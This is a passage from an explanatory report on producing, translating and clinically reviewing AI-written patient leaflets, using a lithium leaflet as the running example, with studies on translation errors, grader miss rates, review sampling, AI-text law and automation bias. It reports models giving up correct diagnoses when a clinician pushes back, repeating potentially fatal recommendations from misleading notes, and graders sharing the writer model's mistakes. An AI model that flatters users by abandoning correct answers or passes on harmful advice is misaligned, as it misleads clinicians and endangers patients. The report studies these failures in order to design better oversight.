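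For the clinic, keeping urgent instructions direct matters more than a high empathy score. Rewriting approved text is a safer way to improve the tone than starting again. In Barone and colleagues' study, models that rephrased physicians' answers stayed closest to the physicians' meaning, and patients preferred the rewritten versions for clarity and emotional tone. However, the researchers measured closeness with a similarity score, which they warn can miss an incorrect dose or an omitted fact.

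### A randomised comparison with expert text

The largest comparison involving intended readers concerns asthma in children. In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 243 health professionals and 276 family members in Shanghai to one of three kinds of text. Each person read five answers and completed a 19-item questionnaire, scored from 19 to 95, on quality, credibility, usefulness and willingness to use the information.

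| Text | Average score from families | Average score from professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Published expert answers | 64.2 | 73.0 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 68.8 | 76.2 |
| Simplified by GPT-4o | 65.5 | 73.0 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, neither kind of GPT-4o text differed significantly from the expert text. Simplification shortened the answers and their sentences but did not raise the ratings, perhaps because about 85% of the family members had a university degree and many may not have needed simpler text.

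These ratings do not show that material written and checked only by AI would do as well. Before the trial, a specialist in children's lung disease screened the generated content, and the team excluded 13 problematic items and kept 87. Participants might not have noticed the problems in the excluded items. Only 7.3% of those who read GPT-4o's text identified it as written by a language model. The trial also measured opinions of the text, not whether families understood it or could act on it.

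### Translation

The rate of dangerous errors introduced by translation depends heavily on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle. Professional translators scored 148 sections in each language without knowing who or what had translated them.

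| Language | Sections with a clinically important error, automatic | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation of the "yellow zone" of an asthma plan, in which a child feels unwell and needs rescue medicine, kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the instruction to take the medicine. In another error, a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube".

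The tool was Microsoft's specialised translation software, so these rates do not apply directly to current language models. The hospital chose it over a language model partly because its staff worried about hallucinations. The professional translations also contained important errors, so they need checking too.

Results for language models are better, at least in widely used languages. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster et al., 2026), Spanish-speaking physicians and interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 emergency department instructions accurate. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey et al., 2026), ChatGPT-4 translated four sets of instructions into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Translators found no potentially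 harmful errors in its 12 translations, but found some in those from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. With so few translations, ChatGPT-4's true rate of such errors could still be as high as 22%.

Small models are a greater risk in less common languages. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two fluent Hausa speakers scored answers to clinical questions in English and Hausa from −1 (actively harmful) to 2 (correct). Five small models that can run on local computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no harmful answers. An organisation that uses a small in-house model for privacy or cost cannot rely on a leading model's results to judge its own.

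*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes an experiment in which automatic tools that estimate translation quality generally helped physicians decide when to rely on a translation, but failed to detect the most clinically severe errors. Some clinicians instead translate the text back into English. This can reveal a missing instruction, but not a medical term that was mistakenly left in English, because the term will look correct in the English version.

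A grader's miss rate can differ between languages, so the clinic needs a set of test leaflets in each one. Translating the English set by machine could distort the results. *HealMed* (2026) compared models' scores on machine-translated medical questions with their scores on expert-reviewed versions. After adjustment for differences in the English versions, the scores differed by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. A fluent speaker should review the test leaflets before the clinic attributes misses to the grader.

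There is much less evidence on cultural adaptation. Wu and colleagues' translators warned that culturally unsuitable terms could be harmful, but their study was not designed to measure how often such terms occur. Some cultural changes also raise new medical questions. For example, a reader taking lithium needs to know whether and how they can fast safely during Ramadan, and rewording "drink plenty of water" does not tell them. The clinic should get the answer from a clinician before the writer model adapts the leaflet.

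### Simulated readers

A language model can play the reader, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *DischargeBench* to test how well eight models explain a patient's care at the end of a hospital stay. They created 320 simulated patients from hospital records, varying their personality, education, health literacy and memory of their medical history. Llama 3.3 played the patients, and a Gemma model graded the conversations.

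Of eight models tested in conversations with simulated patients, GPT-5.5 covered the required topics best, scoring 0.70 out of 1. After each conversation, the patient answered questions about its diagnosis, medicines and follow-up, and GPT-5.5 again scored best, at 0.72. This second score fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones, and all eight models did worst with distrustful patients. This suggests that a clinic should test its material on distrustful readers as well as calm and cooperative ones.

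Two emergency physicians talked with 48 of the simulated patients and agreed in at least 91% of their ratings that the portrayals were realistic. But Jang and colleagues have not compared the results with results from real patients. They also excluded people with psychiatric or cognitive conditions and tested only in English. The simulated patients are therefore a poor substitute for the people who would read the lithium leaflet, some of whom will be unwell, confused or reading in another language.

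A model playing a reader with low literacy can understand difficult text, so its mistakes reflect what it has learned about such readers. It may stumble over "toxicity", as expected, but not make other mistakes that real people make. For example, a real reader may correctly repeat that ibuprofen is unsafe with lithium and then take Nurofen, without realising that it is a brand of ibuprofen.

Graders have a similar difficulty when they judge on behalf of a reader. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, clinicians preferred "pain in the area where her legs and hips meet" for a grade 5 reader, while a model grader preferred "groin pain". The clinicians may have been right, but they were guessing what someone else would understand. Two psychosis specialists had earlier rated university-level text as almost perfectly clear. Only the intended readers can settle these disagreements.

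### A procedure for producing the versions

1. **Decide which versions readers need.** Four reading levels may be unnecessary. The highly educated families in the asthma trial rated the simplified answers about as well as the expert ones, so one plain version may suit most adults. This would reduce the clinic's 24 texts to six.
2. **Fix the safety-critical statements.** A clinician approves one plain wording for each statement, including its exceptions, and a professional translates it. A second fluent speaker then checks the translation. With ten statements and six languages, the clinic has 60 approved passages, which it can use at every reading level.
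3. **Let the writer model vary the rest.** It can change the examples, the explanations, the tone and the order of topics. It should not rewrite the approved passages.
4. **Check every finished version against the same list.** The grader answers all the required-statement questions for each text, and a fluent speaker looks at any failure. Someone also has to read the text around the approved passages, because a sentence such as "a little shaking is nothing to worry about" could weaken the warning that follows.
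5. **Test comprehension with intended readers.** Recruit people who read each language, including some with limited education and some relatives, and ask them to use the leaflet.

The test should ask readers what they would do, because questions like "Was this clear?" only measure their opinion. The clinic could put packets of Nurofen, aspirin and paracetamol on a table and ask which one is suitable for a headache. It could also ask, "It's two in the morning and your brother's speech is slurred. What do you do about his tablets, and who do you call?" The clinic should ask anyone who answers incorrectly to show which sentence they relied on, so that it knows what to reword.

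A small test group will probably find a common misunderstanding but often misses a rare one. If 20% of readers would misread a warning, the chance that at least one of ten people does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 5% would, the chance is 40%. The clinic should therefore treat even one dangerous misreading as a reason to change the wording, and test the new wording with people who have not seen the old one.

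## Deciding what a clinician must review

In a study by Ryan et al. (2026), experts took an average of 18 minutes to fact-check health information, while GPT-4o took 42 seconds. At the experts' pace, checking 1,000 texts would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. A service can easily produce that many, since 42 leaflets in 24 versions each come to just over 1,000.

### Three questions about each text

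A service that cannot have everything read needs a way to sort its material before the drafts arrive. Three questions do most of the work:

- How bad is the harm if the text is wrong?
- Would the reader find out in time?
- Has a test shown that the grader catches this kind of error?

The last two affect how likely it is that a fault goes unnoticed:

chance of an unnoticed fault = chance that the text is faulty × grader's miss rate × chance that the reader does not find out in time

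Suppose a text on lithium interactions has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and the reader has a one in ten chance of finding out in time. If nobody has tested the grader on interactions, it is safest to assume that it misses every fault. The chance that a serious fault gets past both the grader and the reader is then 0.05 × 1 × 0.9 = 4.5%. If the grader has caught all 60 planted errors in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%, but at that rate the chance falls to 0.22%.

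That is a big improvement for one text, but across 150 such texts the chance of at least one unnoticed fault could still be 28%. A service could accept that risk for a poor tip about bedtime routines, but not for an instruction that could poison someone. Texts that could cause the worst harms therefore need a qualified reader even when the grader has done well.

| Material | Harm if it is wrong | Would the reader find out in time? | Evidence on graders | Who should check it |
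|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses and interactions | Poisoning, or treatment that fails | Rarely, since too much lithium may cause no symptoms at first | Better with precise criteria, but omissions are easy to miss | A pharmacist or prescriber, every text |
| Suicide and crisis advice | Death | No, because the reader may act at once | Close agreement with clinicians on chatbot conversations, which are not leaflets | A mental health clinician, every text |
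| When to seek urgent help | Late treatment | Often too late | Self-preference is stronger on emergency referral | A clinician, every text |
| Pregnancy and children | Lasting harm to a baby or child | Sometimes only months later | Graders may apply advice for other adults | A clinician in that field, every text |
| General sleep advice | Usually small | Usually, because the reader can stop if it does not help | Easy for the service to test | A clinician, on a sample |
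| Appointment reminders | A missed visit | Usually, if the reminder has a contact number | An ordinary program does better | A program, every text; a clinician, the template |
| Chemical exposure instructions | Burns, poisoning, death | Rarely | Published scores are too coarse to show which errors graders catch | A safety engineer or toxicologist, every text |

The same subject can belong in different rows for different readers. People with insomnia are often advised to spend less time in bed, but lack of sleep can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. A sleep page in the lithium pack therefore needs a clinician's review, even if the same page on a general website does not.

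Appointment reminders can include clinical instructions as well as a date. A reminder for a lithium blood test, for example, may include when to take the tablets. If the instructions are wrong and the sample is taken too soon after a dose, the lithium level will look too high, and a doctor may reduce a dose that was right. The patient would have no reason to doubt the instructions. A clinician should approve the wording once, and a program can then insert each date from the booking system.

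A doctor is the right reviewer for first aid after chemical exposure, but may not know how far to evacuate people or which gloves resist a particular solvent. Some solvents pass through gloves that still look intact, so a wearer given the wrong gloves may not find out in time. A safety engineer should check the equipment and distances, and a toxicologist should check the effects of exposure.

Limited evidence suggests caution with children's medicines. In Ryan et al.'s study, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B disagreed with both the experts and GPT-4o on one question, about antihistamines for children.

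### Reviewing every text or a sample

Guidance from an NHS library service, *How can I use generative AI tools to create patient information leaflets?*, favours full review. Staff must check the output against the source documents, with subject experts and, for other languages, with fluent speakers. Ryan et al. found that both of their models came close to the experts' accuracy, but they still want human experts to make additional checks, partly because OpenBioLLM-70B omitted an item needed for patient safety from its answers about acne.

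The best argument for having clinicians review everything is that they are less likely than a related grader model to make the same factual mistakes as the writer model, though they also miss some errors. But if reviewers have only 60 hours for 300 hours of reading, they will probably skim, and their 1,000 approvals will be very weak evidence that the material is correct. Delay can also harm patients, because those who start lithium while the new leaflet awaits review get an old one or none.

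The case for sampling rests on results like HealthBench's, where the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. If a second doctor would disagree with the first as often as the grader does, paying for the second doctor seems wasteful.

Matching clinicians' agreement rate is persuasive evidence for a grader on criteria that leave room for judgement, such as whether a leaflet is reassuring enough, but less so on false statements and omissions. A doctor and a grader can have the same agreement rate but miss different faults, and the grader is more likely to share the writer model's mistakes. The matching rate is therefore a good reason to replace the second of two clinical readers with a grader, but not to replace the only one.

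A random sample also protects few readers directly. Clinicians who read 20% of the texts will find about 20% of the faults. They can find more if the same faults recur. Once a clinician finds a leaflet that recommends ibuprofen with lithium, a program can search all the other leaflets for "ibuprofen". This works only for errors that a text search can detect.

On balance, full clinician review is right where an error would cause serious harm and the reader would discover it too late. For the rest, reviewing a sample is reasonable once the grader has passed the service's own test for the relevant types of error.

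### AI systems that outperform physicians

Some would drop routine review altogether. If AI systems know more medicine than the doctors who check their text, review takes time and the doctors may replace correct sentences with wrong ones.

The best evidence for this view is Microsoft's study of its MAI-DxO system, published in Science in October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its ideas as results arrive, which is much closer to clinical practice than the multiple-choice questions that earlier comparisons usually used.

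EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Gaps this wide show that a general physician's memory is a poor standard for judging whether an AI system is right about a rare disease. The physicians did better with references, which suggests that anyone reviewing a leaflet should have the official source open beside it.

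The study is much less informative about leaflets. A diagnostic case has one right answer, and the system could keep asking questions and ordering tests until it found it. A lithium leaflet needs many separate warnings, and no test result will reveal a missing one. Diagnostic skill also doesn't provide the clinic's telephone number or determine whether the leaflet should follow the HSE or the NHS on signs of toxicity.

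The physicians also worked separately from the system, so the study did not measure what they would add as reviewers. On the hard cases, the system was wrong about 17 times in 100. If a physician corrected five of those errors but changed two right answers to wrong ones, the pair would score 86%, better than the system alone. If the physician changed eight right answers to wrong ones, the pair would score 80%, worse than the system alone. A physician who is weaker at diagnosis than the system can therefore still improve its results, but only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Nobody has measured how many errors reviewers correct or introduce in leaflets.

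The cases were simulated, the comparison did not include specialist teams, and the results do not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians.

It makes sense for the clinic to change how reviewers spend their time. They are more useful comparing the leaflet with the official booklet, looking for omissions and settling conflicts between sources than checking each sentence from memory.

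### Dividing 200 reviews among 1,000 texts

In this invented example, a service has 1,000 texts ready for release and time to review 200. At least one of two graders has passed each text. Fifty texts contain a serious fault, though the service does not know this. A fault counts as high-harm if the text belongs to a group that needs full review.

| Texts | Graders disagree | Both graders pass | Total |
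|---|---|---|---|
| High-harm | 20 texts, 6 faulty | 130 texts, 10 faulty | 150 texts, 16 faulty |
| Other | 80 texts, 14 faulty | 770 texts, 20 faulty | 850 texts, 34 faulty |
| Total | 100 texts, 20 faulty | 900 texts, 30 faulty | 1,000 texts, 50 faulty |

The next table assumes that clinicians find every fault in the texts they read. The figures are averages, so they include fractions.

| How the service uses its 200 reviews | High-harm faults found, out of 16 | Other faults found, out of 34 | All faults found, out of 50 |
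|---|---|---|---|
| 200 texts at random | 3.2 | 6.8 | 10 |
| All 100 disagreements, then 100 unanimous passes at random | 7.1 | 16.2 | 23.3 |
| All 150 high-harm texts, then 50 others at random | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| All 150 high-harm texts, then 30 disagreements and 20 unanimous passes from the others | 16 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

A random sample finds the fewest faults. Reviewing the disagreements first finds the most, because a fifth of those texts are faulty, but it lets through about nine high-harm faults. The last plan finds slightly fewer faults overall but lets through no high-harm ones, so it is the best of the four unless the service counts all faults equally, for example by treating a poor sleep tip as being as serious as a missing overdose warning.

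The service should keep the last 20 reviews for texts that both graders passed, even though it could find about three more faults by spending them on disagreements too. In the example, 30 of the 50 faults are in such texts, and on a harder task, even nine models that all agreed have been wrong about one time in eleven. If clinicians never read any of the ordinary texts that both graders passed, the service will have no record of faults that both missed and may conclude that there are none.

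If clinicians find no faults in a batch of 20 texts, the fault rate among ordinary unanimous passes could still be as high as 14%. After 12 such batches without a fault, the limit would be 1.2%, provided that the service has not changed its models or instructions. A program should choose the texts at random, because a person might pick the ones that look suspicious.

The plan no longer works if there are 400 high-harm texts instead of 150. The service should then release only the 200 that clinicians have read, and give readers the official booklets on the other subjects until clinicians can review the rest. Reusing approved passages can also reduce the work, because clinicians only need to check how each text uses them.

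### Binding law on published AI text

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, including public health and consumer safety. This rule does not require them to have the text reviewed.

The organisation does not need a label if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has controlled its content, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) sets out what this means:

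- Reviewers need relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least check the facts.
- Automated review does not count. One of the Commission's examples of inadequate review is a set of AI-written articles that another AI system edits before a person makes a superficial grammar check. A self-verification loop with a proofreader at the end would fail for the same reason.
- A substantive AI change after sign-off ends the exemption. If a clinic has a model simplify or translate an approved leaflet, a person must review the new version or the clinic must label it.
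- The organisation must make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

In the example above, the service could publish the 200 reviewed texts in the EU without a label, but would have to label the other 800. The label would show readers how the service had produced those texts, but would not make the texts any safer.

The duty covers text that a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read. A lithium leaflet on a public website would probably qualify, since the Commission's examples include an article on diets and a disease. Chemical safety instructions on a company's internal network would not, even if the chemicals are dangerous. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act is binding, but the guidelines are the Commission's first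 interpretation of it and may change.

### US state laws on mental health care

US state laws mostly regulate therapy and chatbots, not leaflets. By late July 2026, at least six states had acted against chatbots that offer something close to mental health care, using four different approaches (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*).

Illinois comes closest to requiring clinical review of written material. Its 2025 law requires licensed professionals to review and approve any treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that AI produces (DLA Piper, 2025). The law also bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients. Mondaq's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Regulate the Use of AI* quotes a broad definition of therapeutic communication, which includes written interactions in a clinical setting that address a person's mental health concerns. This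 definition probably excludes a general lithium leaflet on a website, but it could well cover a version that a therapist's software writes for one patient, with advice on that patient's symptoms. The penalty for breaking the law is up to $10,000 per violation.

Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI systems that practise mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose what they are, and its definition covers interactive conversations like those with a therapist, according to HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. Tennessee and Idaho have barred chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

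Yoo, Razmazma and colleagues report in *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare* that California prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed professional oversees them when none does. A clinic there should be very careful about putting "approved by our doctors" on material that only an AI grader has approved.

In January, California's licensing board for therapists described other bills, in Pennsylvania and Florida, that had not yet become law (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The Pennsylvania bill would require disclosure and consent before professionals use AI for some kinds of support. The board's *Bill Analysis* (2026), from May, covers SB 903, a California bill that had also not yet become law and would allow only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy, including through AI.

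### When the material becomes a medical device

Whether a product is legally a medical device in the EU, the UK and the US depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A leaflet that gives every reader the same general information is not normally a device. Software that takes a reader's lithium level and recommends a dose probably is, because its purpose is to guide one person's treatment. A web page can become a device gradually, for example if a clinic adds a symptom checker and then has it recommend treatment.

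The exact boundary varies by jurisdiction, and some AI tools may count as medical devices, according to the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*. An organisation that plans to personalise treatment advice should ask its regulator before building the tool, because clinical review of the text would not replace device approval.

### Voluntary standards and proposals

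The UK's main standard for health information is the PIF TICK, a quality mark that organisations can apply for. The Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership body for people who work in health information, runs it. *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (PIF, 2024) requires a named person who is accountable for quality, a documented production process, version control and a sign-off for each final resource. In September 2024, PIF added requirements on the safe use of AI, according to The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*. PIF also offers a framework for writing an AI policy, *Balancing the risks and benefits of AI*.

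These standards are useful because they require someone to take responsibility for the process and record what happened to each version. But no law requires a clinic to hold the PIF TICK, and a clinic that loses it can still publish leaflets.

Public bodies can also set rules for their own staff. The Government of British Columbia's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* identifies where the province's health ministry and health authorities need human oversight of AI.

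In November 2026, the Patient Information Forum (PIF) and other organisations sent an open letter to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. They asked for minimum safety standards, mandatory warnings on AI-generated health information and a system for verifying trusted sources, building on the PIF TICK. PIF's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* lists 115 signatories, including Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation. PIF has separately told the UK medicines regulator that models providing health advice should count as medical devices.

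The letter is mainly about answers from chatbots and search engines, but one request in it is for guidance that would also help with clinic leaflets. This official guidance would cover high-risk topics where AI systems should send people to trusted information and support. A clinic could compare its own list of high-harm material with it. For now, the clinic has to write the list itself. A clinician should approve the list before anyone starts sorting texts, and a safety specialist should also approve it for chemical hazards.

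## Organising clinical review so that it catches errors

A clinician's approval protects readers only if the clinician would have noticed a fault. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department, which found that the chance of noticing a fault depends heavily on its type. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to either a discharge document that staff assembled from templates or one that a language model drafted and a clinician edited. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with model drafts.

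| Error in the model's drafts | Errors | Corrected by clinicians | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 (18%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 (73%) |

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a manager who only counted edits would have thought review was working well. An invented claim probably stands out to someone who knows the patient, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation may not, because the wrong expansion is also a real medical phrase. For example, "PE" can mean "physical examination" or "pulmonary embolism".

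The trial was small, so the true miss rate for abbreviations could be from about 50% to 89%. No final record for physicians contained a seriously consequential discrepancy, but with only 58 model drafts, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

Reviewers also tend to leave passable text alone. In *Editing with AI*, the eye doctors changed only 34 of 144 drafts when they could edit the text directly. One doctor, who would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". The doctors made 39 deletions but only 14 additions, although a missing warning can be fixed only by adding text.

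Clinicians' choice of drafts follows a similar pattern. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the error rate was 60% lower in the drafts that clinicians used, at 0.27 errors per draft instead of 0.69. But a larger share of the errors in those drafts were subtle, such as failing to refer a patient for urgent care or to explain what to do if symptoms got worse. An automated checker counted the errors, so the figures are approximate.

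Imperfect review is much better than none. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up consultations, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Drafts can also help doctors. In *Editing with AI*, doctors rated answers harmful 14 times when their colleagues wrote them from scratch, and 7 times when their colleagues edited drafts.

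### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and disregard evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, for example by approving a leaflet that recommends ibuprofen with lithium. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them, for example by overlooking a missing painkiller warning.

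*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
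|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The percentages don't apply directly to leaflets, because rating an image is a different task and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. Reviewers who meet errors less often might become even more trusting, but the experiment did not test this.

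Training in AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who received advice containing planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. The system's explanations do not reliably help, and can increase trust in wrong advice. This is another reason to give reviewers the official booklet, open at the right page.

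The effect may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. It found no detectable difference, and so no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. But those physicians could question the patient, whereas a leaflet reviewer may have only the draft.

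### How clinicians' errors spread to models

Clinicians can also mislead models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, in 21 versions with different reasoning settings, on 61 published hospital cases. Each version analysed each case first without notes, then with notes written as if by a clinician. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis even when they had the notes.

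With expert notes, the models included the right diagnosis in their lists of possible diagnoses 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain may have come from copying, because the notes contained the right diagnosis. With misleading notes, which left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once. GPT-5 repeated 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 11.1%, both at their highest reasoning settings. The percentages imply only 27 such recommendations, so small differences between models mean little.

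A clinical reviewer might add the comment "advice on stopping is fine" to a draft before the grader checks it. If the grader then passes the advice because of that comment, the log will contain two approvals based on one person's judgement. The grader's result can also influence the reviewer, who may read a leaflet less carefully after seeing that the grader has passed it.

In the earlier example of 80 faulty leaflets, the grader passed 16. If a clinician working independently misses 30% of those, about 5 reach readers. If seeing that the grader passed a leaflet raises the clinician's miss rate to 60%, about 10 reach readers. The clinic should therefore collect the two verdicts separately and compare them only when both are final.

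When a clinician and the model disagree, arguing with the model is a poor way to settle the difference. GPT-4o always corrected a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 rarely gave up a right diagnosis, but they accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. Whether a model changes its answer after a challenge is therefore weak evidence of whether the clinician was right.

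### When clinicians disagree

Two clinicians can read the same sentence equally carefully and disagree about whether it is faulty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes aligning their use of the scales, then independently rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

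The table shows how reliable one psychiatrist's rating was. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings came from real differences between replies. A value below 0.40 is conventionally called "poor".

| Quality | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 0.204 |
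| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

Jafari and colleagues emphasise how much ratings differed on suicide and self-harm. The ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on self-harm, compared with 0.46 on ADHD. The deviation was marginally higher, above 0.60, on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

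These deviations are smaller than one might expect from the reliability figures. If the four models wrote replies of similar quality, even modest disagreement would produce low reliability, because there was little real variation to detect.

In interviews, each psychiatrist described a consistent clinical outlook:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Replies that avoided active harm generally passed.
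- Psychiatrist B focused on whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe reply that was cold enough to make someone close the chat was a failure.
- Psychiatrist C focused on culture and circumstances. Because a model cannot know these, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

The outlooks explain why agreement on boundaries was so low. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A rated 4. The average of those two ratings is 3, which neither psychiatrist would accept. Conflicting instructions can't be averaged, such as when one clinician wants readers with slurred speech to call 999 and another wants them to ring their doctor.

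This limits how far a clinic can treat a clinician's verdict as the correct answer. If a score of 3 is a pass, a grader that copied A perfectly would pass all 360 replies, but by C's standard at least 332 of them should fail. A clinic that tests its grader against one clinician is therefore partly measuring whether the grader and that clinician have the same standards.

The study had only three raters, all trained in the US. Each rated every reply once, so it can't show whether they would rate the same reply the same way again. Clinicians who used the detailed VERA-MH rubric agreed closely on suicide risk, so the study's results don't mean that such agreement is impossible.

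Reviewers can settle a factual question by checking a source. If they disagree about whether the leaflet gives the same blood test interval as the HSE booklet, the reviewer who finds the right passage is correct, even if two colleagues disagree. The clinic should instead ask some readers whether the opening is too alarming, because that depends on them. Official sources differ on whether slurred speech calls for an ambulance or a call to the doctor. This is a judgement about risk, so someone has to decide for the clinic.

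Reviewers, like graders, need precise questions, even about facts. When psychiatrists gave each whole reply a single score out of 5 for "correctness", the reliability of their scores was only 0.204. Reviewers should agree much more on a question such as "Does the interval match the booklet?"

### A review procedure

| Step | For the lithium leaflet | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List the required statements before reading | A pharmacist notes what the leaflet must contain, then compares these notes with the clinic's list and the draft | Reasonable, because omissions are hard to see, but untested with leaflet reviewers |
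| Hide the grader's score | The pharmacist records a verdict before seeing the grader's | Reasonable, because wrong suggestions mislead clinicians, but hiding a grader's score is untested |
| Show the sources | The booklet's passage on painkillers appears beside the leaflet's | Tested on medical questions, with mixed results |
| Plant errors | Some drafts lack the painkiller warning | Tested as a way to measure clinicians, but not as a way to make them more careful |
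| Use two reviewers for high-harm texts | A pharmacist and a mental health nurse read the draft separately | Reasonable, but untested on leaflets |
| Record disagreements and name who decides | The lead clinician chooses the advice on slurred speech and writes down why | Reasonable, but untested |

**Showing sources** can help or mislead reviewers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions. The physicians then saw a model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

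| Situation | Physician thought a citation supported the model | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

A citation that seemed to support a wrong answer was therefore dangerous. However, the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the numbers in the bottom row are small and physicians who already found the model convincing may have been quicker to see support in its citations.

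The clinic can reduce this risk by choosing the passages itself. The reviewer should read the booklet's passage and note what patients need to do before reading the leaflet's version.

The same results suggest that a list of required statements won't always stop reviewers from accepting the model's errors. All the physicians had recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. Reviewers should therefore have to give a written reason, with a source, before removing anything from their list.

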